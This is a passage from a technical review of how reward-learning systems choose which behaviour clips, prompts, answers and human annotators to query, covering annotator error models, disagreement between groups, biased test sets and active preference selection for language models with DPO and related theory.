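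A person can also supply the behaviour. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, had someone play the racing game inside the learned simulator and deliberately visit some unsafe states. Five minutes of play supplied all the clips they needed. ReQueST took over three minutes to compute each clip, or four hours in total for its best model. On a standard measure of diversity, the player's clips scored 25.64 and ReQueST's 14.38. The agent trained on the player's clips also drove better on average, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), and it left the road about as often as the ReQueST agent. In early trials, other ways of sampling clips from the player's runs were no better than picking them at random. The method requires someone who can control the agent, which is easy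 with a toy car but much harder with a many-jointed robot.

Another precaution is to avoid relying on the simulator where it has little data. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that asks humans about trajectories simulated from recorded data. It reached better policies with far fewer questions than a method that chose from the recordings. The paper reports that this precaution, called pessimism, was crucial. One test environment simulates sepsis treatment, where trying treatments on real patients just to ask about them would be unacceptable.

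### Learning about danger without causing it

An environment model can only predict accidents if its training data contain something like them. The 2019 experiments collected these data through random behaviour, which may itself visit unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues reply that the model has to be trained only once and can then serve many tasks, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace random behaviour.

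The 3D experiments support part of this reply. Removing every recording in which a contractor fell or touched a block made no significant difference to the agent's safety. Recordings from near the edge were apparently enough, because people could mark the approach to the edge as bad.

Some dangers have no such margin. In an example from Rahtz and colleagues, a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, and the state is safe until the robot lets go. They suggest recording plastic cups being dropped and hoping that the model generalises. Kazantzidis and colleagues similarly recommend staging accidents, such as a car rolling gently into foam. Neither approach helps with dangers that nobody has thought to stage.

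### Flaws in the network

An optimiser that searches for disagreement can find inputs on which the networks differ for no useful reason. BALD already tends to pick outliers from a large pool, and a generator is in effect an unlimited pool. Searching for novelty can fail in the same way. In the racing game with λ at zero, it led to the blank area outside the map. On handwritten digits, it produced grainy images of the same few digits, and after the early rounds the reward model learned faster without these images.

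Generating behaviour with high predicted reward is meant to expose flaws in the reward model. The deployed agent will also search for whatever scores highest, so it may run into the same errors, and labels that correct them are worth collecting. The argument is weaker for generating behaviour on which reward networks disagree, since they can disagree about a state that no agent will ever reach. RUNE partly avoids this problem because its agent can earn a bonus only in states it reaches. ReQueST relies on λ and on a compressed description of each state, which makes meaningless images less likely but doesn't rule them out.

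### Language models and video models as generators

A language model can write the behaviour as a program. In *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the model plans a task such as opening a door, writes code for each step, and runs the code with different starting positions and settings. The pool therefore contains purposeful attempts before the agent has learned anything. Wang and colleagues assume only that comparing these attempts with the agent's early, aimless behaviour is informative, not that the attempts are good. Without these attempts, the agent learned more slowly at first but eventually performed about as well, and the annotators were undecided more often.

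PRIMT also generates near-copies of trajectories. After a clear preference, the language model changes the winning trajectory at one critical step, for example by closing the gripper slightly too late, and keeps the copy if it judges the change to have made it worse. The reward model then learns which step made the difference. Leaving out these copies lowered the final success rate significantly. The tests covered two tasks with five runs each, and all the labels came from language and vision models, so the results don't show whether people would find the comparisons useful.

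Video models have improved a great deal since the blurry apples of 2022, but a clear picture can still show the wrong outcome. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, measured how much a modern video model helps in judging a robot arm's actions. Their reward model had to pick the best of five short action sequences:

| What the reward model saw | Best sequence picked |
|---|---|
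| Starting image, instruction and actions | 29.95% |
| The same, plus imagined video | 33.07% |
| The same, plus video of the real outcome | 50.52% |

Imagined video provided only about 15% of the improvement that real video did. The judge was a network, but a person would also give the wrong label if the imagined video showed a successful grasp that would have slipped in reality.

Kong and colleagues therefore trained a second model to recognise cases where the imagined video had led to a high score but the real outcome was poor. Using it to choose which recordings a robot policy should imitate raised the policy's success rate by 1.47 percentage points. A similar model could screen imagined clips before people see them, but it would need real outcomes to learn from. Kong and colleagues used 32,000 pairs of real and imagined runs to train and test their models.

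## How human error and effort change the choice

People mislabel clips of both real and imagined behaviour. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, note that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three well-known language-model projects. Acquisition functions account for errors by assuming a formula, usually Bradley-Terry, in which errors are common when two clips have similar rewards and rare when the gap is large. But people also make errors because the camera angle is bad, they are tired, or they have forgotten a mistake the robot made early in the clip.

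A system that looks for hard cases runs into these errors more often than one that asks at random. Near-ties and confusing clips keep the prediction close to 50%, so uncertainty sampling selects them, and people err most on them. Suppose half of an ensemble is certain that A is better and the other half is certain of B. If the annotator is right with probability q, the answer provides 1 − h(q) bits, where h is the entropy function used for information gain:

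| Chance that the label is right | Information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

One label that is right 90% of the time gives about as much information as 18 labels that are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote needs about 40 of the weaker labels to reach 90% reliability.

The problem is worse if the system assumes that people answer correctly 90% of the time when the true rate is 60%. After two answers in favour of A, it assigns a 99% probability to A being better, when the probability should be 69%. The question then looks settled, so the system has no reason to ask it again.

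### B-Pref's simulated annotators

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to measure how much such failings matter. Programs with access to the true reward answer the questions, and each program except the first has one human weakness:

| Annotator | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Random by formula | Picks according to Bradley-Terry |
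| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however easy the question |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Tie-calling | Answers "equal" if the rewards are close |

For the last two, the threshold is 10% of the current policy's average reward over a clip of that length. The short-sighted annotator gives about 65% of the weight to the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. Real people combine several weaknesses, but testing one at a time separates their effects. *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from noisy preferences, uses some of the same programs.

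Lee and colleagues first compared two training methods that both chose questions by ensemble disagreement. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the oracle and from the annotators that skipped questions or called ties. They often did poorly when the annotator gave wrong answers, whether the error rate was set by a formula or fixed at 10%. On Quadruped, the walking task with a four-legged robot, skips and ties led to better results than the oracle's answers.

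They then compared four selection rules on Quadruped, with ten runs each: random selection, disagreement, entropy and coverage. Coverage spreads the questions out so that every candidate is close to a selected one. Disagreement and entropy did best. Coverage was no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

The annotator that could call ties answered "equal" more often to questions chosen by disagreement or entropy than to other questions. This suggests that these rules select more near-ties, but the agents trained on their questions still earned more reward. Near-ties apparently do little harm if the annotator can call them ties.

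The evidence is less clear for annotators that give wrong answers. Lee and colleagues plot the results for each type of annotator but don't give numbers. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) concludes from the benchmark that the best rule depends on the type of annotator. Since the comparison of rules covers only one task, it doesn't justify a fixed recommendation for each type of error.

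### Modelling a constant error rate

The simplest remedy is to assume that some answers are careless, as Christiano and colleagues did. With their figure of 10% random answers,

P(annotator picks A) = 0.9 × P(A preferred) + 0.05

Suppose the reward model scores A 6 points above B and the annotator picks B. Under plain Bradley-Terry, the slope of the loss is almost 1, its maximum, so this one answer strongly affects the reward model. With the error term, the slope is only 0.04, because a slip by the annotator explains the answer much better than a large error in the reward model does.

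Lee and colleagues tried a related technique called label smoothing, which trains the reward model on targets of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. It made little difference on a walking task where the mistaken annotator answered 500 questions. This may be because label smoothing barely discounts surprising answers. In the example above, the slope would still be about 0.95.

A constant error rate also doesn't steer the system away from confusing clips. The formula above multiplies the variance of every pair's predictions by 0.81, so a ranking by ensemble variance stays the same. The ranking changes only if the error rate depends on the question, as it does when information gain favours easy questions.

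### "Cannot tell" and the price of a question

Annotators need two ways to decline a choice: "equally good" and "cannot tell". The system should treat "equally good" as a label and discard the question if the answer is "cannot tell". Without a "cannot tell" option, unreadable clips can end up counting as neutral behaviour, as they did in the 3D arena.

A skipped question still takes time. The system can allow for this with

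value per second = P(annotator answers) × information / expected time

Suppose people spend 12 seconds on a confusing pair, skip it half the time, and are right 60% of the time when they answer. They spend 4 seconds on a clear pair, always answer, and are right 90% of the time. The clear pair then gives about 110 times as much information per second. Recorded response times would provide the data for such estimates.

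Freedman and colleagues simulated a vaccine trial in which medical tests stood in for annotators. They priced a symptom survey at $1.20, or ten minutes' pay at the US minimum wage. The more accurate antigen and PCR tests cost $42 and $62. At each step, their planner chose between vaccinating someone and paying for a test. It identified the best vaccine with few expensive tests. A policy that never tested anyone earned slightly more reward on average but couldn't identify the best vaccine.

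### Choosing the annotator together with the question

Donmez and Carbonell introduced a general form of this problem in 2008 under the name proactive learning. Ordinary active learning assumes a single annotator who is always right, always answers and charges the same for every question. Proactive learning drops all four assumptions and chooses the question and the annotator together, to get the most benefit from a fixed budget. By the table above, an annotator who is right 75% of the time is better value than one who is right 90% of the time if they charge less than about a third as much.

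Most later methods for classification simplified this. According to *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021), many pick the most useful question first, then give it to the annotator with the best estimated performance on it. The survey warns that wrong early labels can make these estimates unreliable, so some methods try out the annotators for a while before favouring any.

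Daniels-Koch and Freedman brought the problem to RLHF. They simulated four annotators, each reliable only for one kind of behaviour, and trained agents with PEBBLE, the method that recalculates old rewards. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation:

| Annotator | Question | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
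| Most expert | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the annotator more than tripled the reward on the walking task. The gain in pole balancing is uncertain because the runs varied widely. The third and fourth rows address pairs that no annotator can judge well because the two clips fall into different people's specialities. Pairing similar clips avoids this problem, but on its own it may favour uninformative questions. In these tests, the system knew how expert each annotator was on each question, which it wouldn't with real people.

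### When a less reliable annotator tells more

The most reliable annotator is not always the best one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives each annotator a reliability β, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose the system already knows that A is better, but not whether it is better by 1 or by 3. An annotator with β = 10 picks A practically every time either way, so the system learns almost nothing from the answer. An annotator with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so an answer provides 0.07 bits of information. The size of the gap can matter to a policy, for example when a robot has to decide how long a detour to take to avoid a vase.

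In a simulated restaurant recommender with 21 annotators, Barnett and colleagues queried whichever annotator would reduce the expected error most. This worked better than always querying the most reliable annotator or choosing one at random. The method selected reliable annotators first, to learn which options were better, and less reliable ones later, to learn how much better those options were.

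This result depends on the error formula. If an annotator errs 10% of the time through inattention, mistakes are equally common for small and large gaps, so they provide no information about the size of the gap. Before using less reliable annotators, a developer should check that they make more mistakes when the gap is smaller.

Freedman and colleagues' system plans several steps ahead instead of one. It recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were relevant. The system earned more reward when it chose which professor to ask than when one was assigned at random, and with random assignment it usually failed to find the best conference. But the choice was unusually important here, because one professor answered at random and another nearly so.

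Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate annotators' reliability by asking them all about the same pair. The reliability of an annotator who picks the better option with probability q is proportional to log(q / (1 − q)). By this measure, someone who picks it 90% of the time is twice as reliable as someone who picks it 75% of the time. In simulations, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061 on a scale where the best annotator scores 1. The researchers call this accurate, though it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25.

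People may also know more about some subjects than others. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each annotator a separate reliability for each subject, such as law or music, and choose the question and the annotator jointly. They use D-optimal design, a statistical method that makes the overall uncertainty about the reward model's weights as small as possible. For a pair with a gap of 1, the information about these weights is proportional to

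β² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the annotator picks the better option. This is 0.20 for β = 1, reaches its maximum of 0.44 at β = 2.4, and falls to 0.17 for β = 5. The most useful annotator for this pair is therefore right about 92% of the time, and one who is right 99% of the time is less useful than one who is right 73% of the time.

Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is asymptotically the most precise by this criterion, and report that their method beats those that choose only the question or only the annotator. The proof assumes that the annotators' reliabilities are known and that the reward is linear in fixed features. In practice, they estimate the reliabilities from past labels.

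### Crowds of unknown reliability

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate annotators' reliability while the agent learns. The agent receives a reward from its environment, and annotators also label single actions "right" or "wrong". The system alternates between estimating which actions are best and estimating how often each annotator is right. After an episode, it queries annotators about the actions for which the first estimate is least certain.

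Four simulated annotators were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The 30% annotator is more useful than the 60% one if the system accounts for their error rates. It can reverse the 30% annotator's verdicts, which then give 0.12 bits each, four times as much as the 60% annotator's.

In a separate test without active selection, agents that assumed a fixed reliability of 80% did poorly when the true figure was different, while agents that estimated it did well throughout. Agents that knew the true figure did even better.

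The benefit of choosing questions varied with the task. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the agent had to keep blood glucose within a healthy range:

| Simulated patient | No feedback | Random questions | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% of the time | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

These figures are averages over training with five random seeds. Chosen questions also helped on the most constrained map of Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole. The score for learning speed there was 26.4 with chosen questions and 19.1 with random ones. On an easy map, the scores were 38.6 and 38.3. Erskine and colleagues suggest that where many routes are good, the agent is unsure which action is best even though the choice hardly matters. Their method uses a table of states and corrects the policy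 directly, so it has not yet been tried with a neural reward model.

### When annotators want different things

All these methods for choosing annotators assume that everyone has the same goal and that some people judge it less accurately than others. Freedman and colleagues explicitly set differences in values aside. But if half of a household wants clean glasses in the cupboard and half wants them on the table, neither half is making an error. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 reduces the margin of error on that split from about 10 percentage points to about 1, but it doesn't settle where the glasses should go.

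A single reward model fitted to these labels gives both options the same score, just as it would if everyone thought they were equally good. A rule that avoids aleatoric uncertainty therefore stops selecting the pairs that people disagree about. The policy may then choose either option, and half the household will be unhappy with it.

Estimating reliability can make this worse. If the system judges annotators by how often they agree with the majority, it will rate a consistent minority as unreliable and ask them less often. A method that reverses the verdicts of annotators who usually disagree with the majority would count the minority's votes as support for what they oppose. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased reliability estimates could lead a system to ask some groups too rarely, and suggest audits and fairness constraints.

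Asking the same person twice helps tell the two cases apart. If the household is split into two equal camps, people will usually repeat their own answer, while two members chosen at random will agree only about half the time. If everyone is guessing, people will contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. The test isn't conclusive, because people may remember their first answer, and a whole group can consistently make the same mistake. For instance, an annotator who always overlooks the start of a clip can look like someone with unusual tastes.

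A reward model that takes the respondent's identity as an input can learn the preferences of disagreeing groups separately, which makes it useful to ask a new owner questions that reveal which group they belong to. This works for a household robot that serves one person at a time, but a robot in a shared kitchen still needs one rule for everyone. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey of the statistics of RLHF lists several possible targets, including the average preference, a separate preference for each group, and a compromise that holds up across groups. Someone has to choose the target before the system can work out which labels are informative, because an acquisition function can't make that choice.

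### Why chosen labels make a poor test set

Active selection also distorts the collected labels, even if all of them are correct. They over-represent whatever the rule found interesting, so accuracy on them isn't the accuracy to expect on the agent's ordinary behaviour. Suppose 80% of the pairs that the agent produces are easy and 20% are hard, but only 10% of the chosen pairs are easy:

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Ordinary behaviour | Chosen labels |
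|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 95% | 60% | 88% | 63.5% |
| Reward model 2 | 90% | 70% | 86% | 72% |

The chosen labels make both reward models look much worse than they are and rank the worse one first. The comparison is especially unfair to the model used to select the questions, because the questions were chosen to be hard for it.

The usual remedy is a separate test set of randomly drawn questions, which the system never uses for training or for choosing further questions. With 400 such labels, a measured accuracy of 88% has a margin of error of about 3 points. These labels can't be used for training, but without them a developer can't tell whether active selection is working. The test set also has to be renewed as the policy changes, so that its questions come from the current policy's behaviour.

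If the system draws each question with a known probability, an alternative is to weight each label by the inverse of that probability. This fails when the system always picks the highest-scoring questions, because most candidates then have no chance of selection and reweighting cannot make up for their missing labels.

The test set also needs annotators chosen at random from the people whose approval the system is meant to predict. If only annotators with high reliability scores label it, their labels may leave out the same minority that the training labels did.

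## Choosing prompts and answers for language models

When the agent is a chatbot, the prompt takes the place of the starting state and the answer is the behaviour to judge. The system can choose which prompts to ask about, which answers to compare, or both. New behaviour is easy to produce because a language model can write many different answers to the same prompt. Sixteen answers per prompt make 120 pairs, so 1,000 prompts give 120,000 candidate queries.

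Prompts and answers need to be chosen for different reasons. If a reward model has never learned from a medical question, comparisons of cooking advice won't teach it what people want from medical advice. But asking people to compare answers to an unfamiliar prompt is useless if both answers have the same content.

### Keeping the prompts varied

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, tested active learning on the Reddit summaries where Gleave and Irving had found no benefit from it. The pool of comparisons covers only about 14,000 distinct posts, and each post appears in six or seven comparisons on average. If a post is unlike the reward models' training data, all its comparisons tend to get high BALD scores. When Melo and colleagues filled batches with the highest-scoring comparisons, only about 70% of the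 prompts in a batch were distinct.

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for variety:

score = information gain + weight × entropy of the chosen prompts

The information gain is BALD's. The entropy measures how widely the chosen prompts are spread out. To compute it, the system represents each prompt by the list of numbers in the language model's last layer, where similar texts usually lie close together. For a candidate prompt x, the part of the entropy that matters is

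log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d

D(x) is twice the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour among all prompts, n(x) is the number of chosen prompts within that neighbourhood, and d is the length of the list. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. The first term favours prompts that have few others near them. The second term lowers the score by 1/d for the first chosen neighbour, 1/(2d) for the second and 1/(3d) for the third. The system updates these counts after every pick, so choosing one prompt lowers the scores of similar prompts without new labels or retraining.

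Melo and colleagues built the ensemble from small networks trained on top of a frozen language model, which let them use models with up to 140 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer human labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on the Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles. BALD alone was no better than random selection on the Reddit posts but helped on the news articles. With base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still saved about a third of the labels on the Reddit posts and BALD still saved none, so the small size of earlier models doesn't explain BALD's failure there.

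Redundant prompts probably don't fully explain the 2022 result either. Gleave and Irving picked each question from 16 random candidates, which makes it harder for one post to fill a batch. Part of BAL-PM's saving may be specific to this pool, because random selection would also avoid exact repeats if every prompt occurred only once. Melo and colleagues tested how well the reward models predicted preferences but didn't use those models to train a language model.

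The variety term has a weakness too, because BAL-PM may use labels on nonsensical prompts if they are scattered widely in the language model's representation and so appear unexplored.

### Fisher information on the last layer

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, get variety and informativeness from a single formula. It comes from experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing measurements. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of the features in the reward model's last hidden layer. Write φ(A) for the features of answer A and p for the predicted probability that A beats B. The Fisher information of a set of questions is then the matrix

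F = Σ p(1 − p) (φ(A) − φ(B)) (φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ

and it describes how precisely the answers will determine the weights. D-optimal design, which Liu, Shi and Sun used to choose annotators, selects the questions that give F the largest determinant.

Suppose there are two features, detail and politeness, and the system can ask two questions, each with a predicted probability of 50%. If both pairs differ by 1 in detail and not at all in politeness, the determinant is 0, because the answers give no information about the weight of politeness. If one pair differs by 1 only in detail and the other by 1 only in politeness, the determinant is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. If the predicted probability for the politeness question is 99% instead, the determinant falls to 0.25 × 0.0099, or about 0.0025.

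The formula therefore favours pairs of answers that have very different features but where it is uncertain which one people will prefer. These two aims conflict because very different answers often have very different rewards, which makes the preferred one easy to predict. The usual compromise is to choose pairs with a moderate difference in reward. Shen and colleagues compare this to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

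Searching all possible batches is infeasible, so Shen and colleagues start with the whole pool, compute for each question how much the determinant would fall if that question counted slightly less, and keep the questions with the largest effect. This is fast enough to choose questions while a user waits.

Researchers tested eight selection methods on answers from three open language models with two to eight billion parameters. In each round, the system drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, and existing reward models acted as annotators. D-optimal design and a version that also counts the information from earlier labels did best at ranking new answers and at picking the best of 500 answers. Their results also varied less between runs than those of the other methods, which included BatchBALD and entropy. Smaller batches improved the results, and refitting took only a few minutes because the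 reward model was a small network that took stored features as input.

Shen and colleagues also let the system compare answers to different prompts, which improved all the methods in most cases, entropy the most. A reward model can score any two answers, but a person may find it hard to decide whether a good recipe is better than a good translation, so this finding needs to be tested with people. The method also depends on features that already capture what people care about.

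### Selection for direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the change in the model's own probabilities as the reward:

r(x, y) = β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability before preference training, and β is a constant. If β is 0.1, an answer A that training has made 1,000 times more probable has a reward of 0.69, and an answer B that it has made ten times less probable has a reward of −0.23. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives A a 72% chance of being preferred. DPO adjusts the language model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

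Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, choose questions for DPO in two stages. From a random draw of prompts, they keep those on which the model's answers are most varied, as measured by

entropy(x) ≈ −(1/N) Σ log π(yₙ | x)

over N sampled answers. The log probability of an answer adds up over all its words, so prompts that call for long answers tend to score higher. The system then generates two answers to each remaining prompt and asks about the pairs with the largest gap |r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)|.

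This second stage is the opposite of uncertainty sampling, because it selects the pairs on which the model is most confident. Muldrew and colleagues want to catch confident mistakes, since those produce the largest updates. Whether this works depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model is 95% sure and right 95% of the time, the expected slope of the loss, which sets the size of the update, is only 0.095, compared with 0.5 for a pair on which it is 50% sure. The confident pair matches that only if the model is right no more than half the time on such pairs, which is plausible early in training but not later.

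In tests on models with about a billion parameters, the approach raised the win rate by 1% to 6% on average over random selection. The labels came from GPT-4, which produced the same label more than 90% of the time when asked twice, compared with about 60% for the cheaper GPT-3.5.

Ji and colleagues use the reverse rule in ADPO, the practical version of their active-query algorithm. ADPO requests a label only if the reward gap is small. If the gap is large, it trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a human label. The table shows results for a model with seven billion parameters. The average covers six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

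| Training | Labels | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| DPO, partway through | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| DPO, complete | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
| ADPO without its own predictions as labels | 38,000 | 58.46 | 41.39 | 29.26 |

Ji and colleagues emphasise that ADPO, with about half the labels, beat DPO trained on all of them. But DPO had itself almost reached its final average after 35,700 labels, about half the total. ADPO's lead over DPO at that point comes entirely from TruthfulQA, and it was slightly behind on average on the other five benchmarks. When ADPO did not use its own predictions as labels, it scored below the partly trained DPO. The gain therefore seems to come from those extra labels and not from the choice of questions.

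Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVEDPO*, use neither the largest nor the smallest gap. Their criterion resembles D-optimal design, but with the gradient of the language model's implicit reward in place of last-layer features. This gradient lists how the reward would change with each of the model's parameters. With g for the difference between the gradients of the two answers,

score = √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

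where V adds up g gᵀ over all the questions chosen so far. A pair scores high if learning from it would change the model in a direction that earlier questions have not covered. For example, if V is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a difference of length 1 scores 0.32 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

A full gradient is as large as the model. Lin and colleagues therefore compute it only for a small set of added weights and compress it to 8,192 numbers by random projection. They also scale every gradient to norm 1, because a gradient's size depends on the length of the answer and the rule would otherwise select partly by answer length. The method still has to run the language model forwards and backwards on every candidate.

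They tested ActiveDPO on three models with two to seven billion parameters, using 50 labels per round from a pool of 3,000 pairs. A reward model trained on human preferences both labelled the pairs and scored the final answers. ActiveDPO achieved higher rewards than random selection and two other active methods, although its lead on one Llama-2 task mostly disappeared by the last round. Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well on Gemma. On Llama-2, it started well but ended worse than random selection, as one would expect if confident mistakes become rare during training.

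Lin and colleagues also tested whether different models need different labels. They trained two copies of Gemma on separate sets of example answers, divided a preference dataset into three clusters by content, and trained both copies on each cluster. One cluster gave the second copy its best win rate and the first copy its worst. Labels chosen for one model may therefore be a poor choice for its successor, which weakens the case for paying for a carefully selected dataset to reuse. But the experiment compared fixed clusters, so it doesn't show that the gradient score would have picked the right cluster for each copy.

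### What the guarantees promise

Several of these methods come with theorems. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, study an algorithm that selects the prompt and both answers by how uncertain the difference in reward is. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, so the dimension d is the number of weights to learn. After T labels, they look at the prompt on which the resulting policy does worst. With high probability, the reward it loses there is at most about

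d × √(κ / T)

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the rewards. Quadrupling the number of labels halves this limit. The constant κ grows with the largest possible reward gap, because answers to one-sided comparisons reveal little. It is 4 if every comparison is a coin flip and about 150 if gaps can reach 5.

Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, one feature determines the right answer to every prompt except one, which also depends on a second feature. A learner that never sees that prompt gives all the weight to the first feature and answers the prompt wrongly. With a million prompts and 1,000 random labels, this happens at least 99.8% of the time. But the theorem is only about performance on the worst prompt, and a policy that fails on one prompt in a million would still do very well on average. The result matters most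 where a rare mistake would be very harmful.

In a test on film reviews, their method predicted preferences better with 5% of the labels than random selection did with 40%. In both this test and a second one on dialogue, it also won 60% of comparisons between the final models. They had deliberately filled more than half the dialogue pool with near-ties, which made careful selection more valuable.

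Ji and colleagues' algorithm asks at most about d²/Δ² questions however long it runs, where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap in reward between a best answer and an inferior one. The total reward it loses is also limited, to about d²/Δ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit on questions is 400 with 10 features and a gap of 0.5, and 1.7 billion with 4,096 features and a gap of 0.1. The algorithm may need far fewer questions than this, but a developer can't use the limit to plan how many to ask. The algorithm also needs to know Δ in advance.

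Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, gave the first bound on the number of labels for this problem that depends on how hard the particular comparisons are. They aim to predict the better answer in every pair in the pool, and their Δ is the smallest reward gap between the two answers in any pair. They criticise D-optimal design and similar criteria for considering how uncertain a reward difference is but not whether that uncertainty leaves the better answer in doubt.

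Suppose the estimated lead of A over B is 3, with a margin of error of 2. The true lead is then between 1 and 5, so A wins either way. For another pair, the estimated lead is 0.2 with a margin of error of 0.5, so either answer could be better. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the highest

margin of error − |estimated lead|

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. A rule based on the margin of error alone would ask about the first.

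For d pairs that have nothing in common, where every reward gap is 1 except for one small gap ε, a rule based on the margin of error needs about d/ε² labels, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, up to constants and logarithms. For their more elaborate algorithm, Zhao and Jun prove that the main term of the limit is close to the best possible as long as reward gaps are bounded. This algorithm has to collect a second set of answers to all its chosen questions before the final fit, because the confidence bound holds only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers.

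Half of the 200 labels in the example go to a pair in which people prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture such fine differences, including those between second-best and third-best answers. For training a policy, however, a mistake about two nearly equal answers does almost no harm. Zhao and Jun leave open how predicting fine differences better affects the final language model.

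Large networks break most of the assumptions behind these theorems. Fine-tuning changes the features, which the proofs assume are fixed. The reward may not be a weighted sum of any set of features, and people may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The gap Δ can be almost zero, since a language model can easily write two equally good answers. Freezing the network below the last layer keeps the features fixed, but the other problems remain.

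The theory applies less directly to methods for DPO. Lin and colleagues derive their score from a result about very wide, fully connected networks and argue that the result also applies to transformers, the architecture of language models. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) proposes a DPO rule based on confidence intervals for the reward, but this rule lacks the guarantee that the paper's original rule had. It is therefore better to treat the theorems as reasons to try a rule than as predictions of how many labels it will save.

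### Separating selection from continual updating

The largest reported saving comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. A reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from real human feedback, simulated the annotators. It turned the scores of two answers into a probability and drew the choice at random from it. The researchers used 200,000 prompts in random order for training and another 1,000 for the final test. They compared four methods:

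| Method | When the models change | Which answers the annotator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the labels | Two random answers from the original model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels | Two random answers from the latest model |
| Online | After every 64 labels | Two at random out of 16 from the current model |
| Information-directed | After every 64 labels | The most informative pair out of the same 16 |

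The last method uses the 100 heads described in the section on uncertainty estimates. Each head predicts the winner of each of the 120 pairs, and the system asks about the pair for which the heads' predictions have the highest variance. For a prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", and only that comparison could teach the reward model anything about the right classification.

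With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate of offline training on 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated annotator prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's.

Only part of this tenfold saving comes from selection, because online training with random pairs also did much better than offline training. In online training, unlike in offline training, the annotator sees answers from the current model, the reward model keeps learning, and the policy also trains on the answers that the reward model rates highest and lowest. The effect of selection is the difference between the online and information-directed methods. Asghari and colleagues plot a clear advantage for selection but don't state how many labels it saved. The periodic method can't be used to divide up the saving at 20,000 labels, because its first update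 comes only after 25,600.

Continual updating also needed a fix to work at all over long runs. In earlier online methods, performance collapsed after a certain amount of training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number ε to the training signal:

signal for answer A = P(A preferred to B) − ½ + ε

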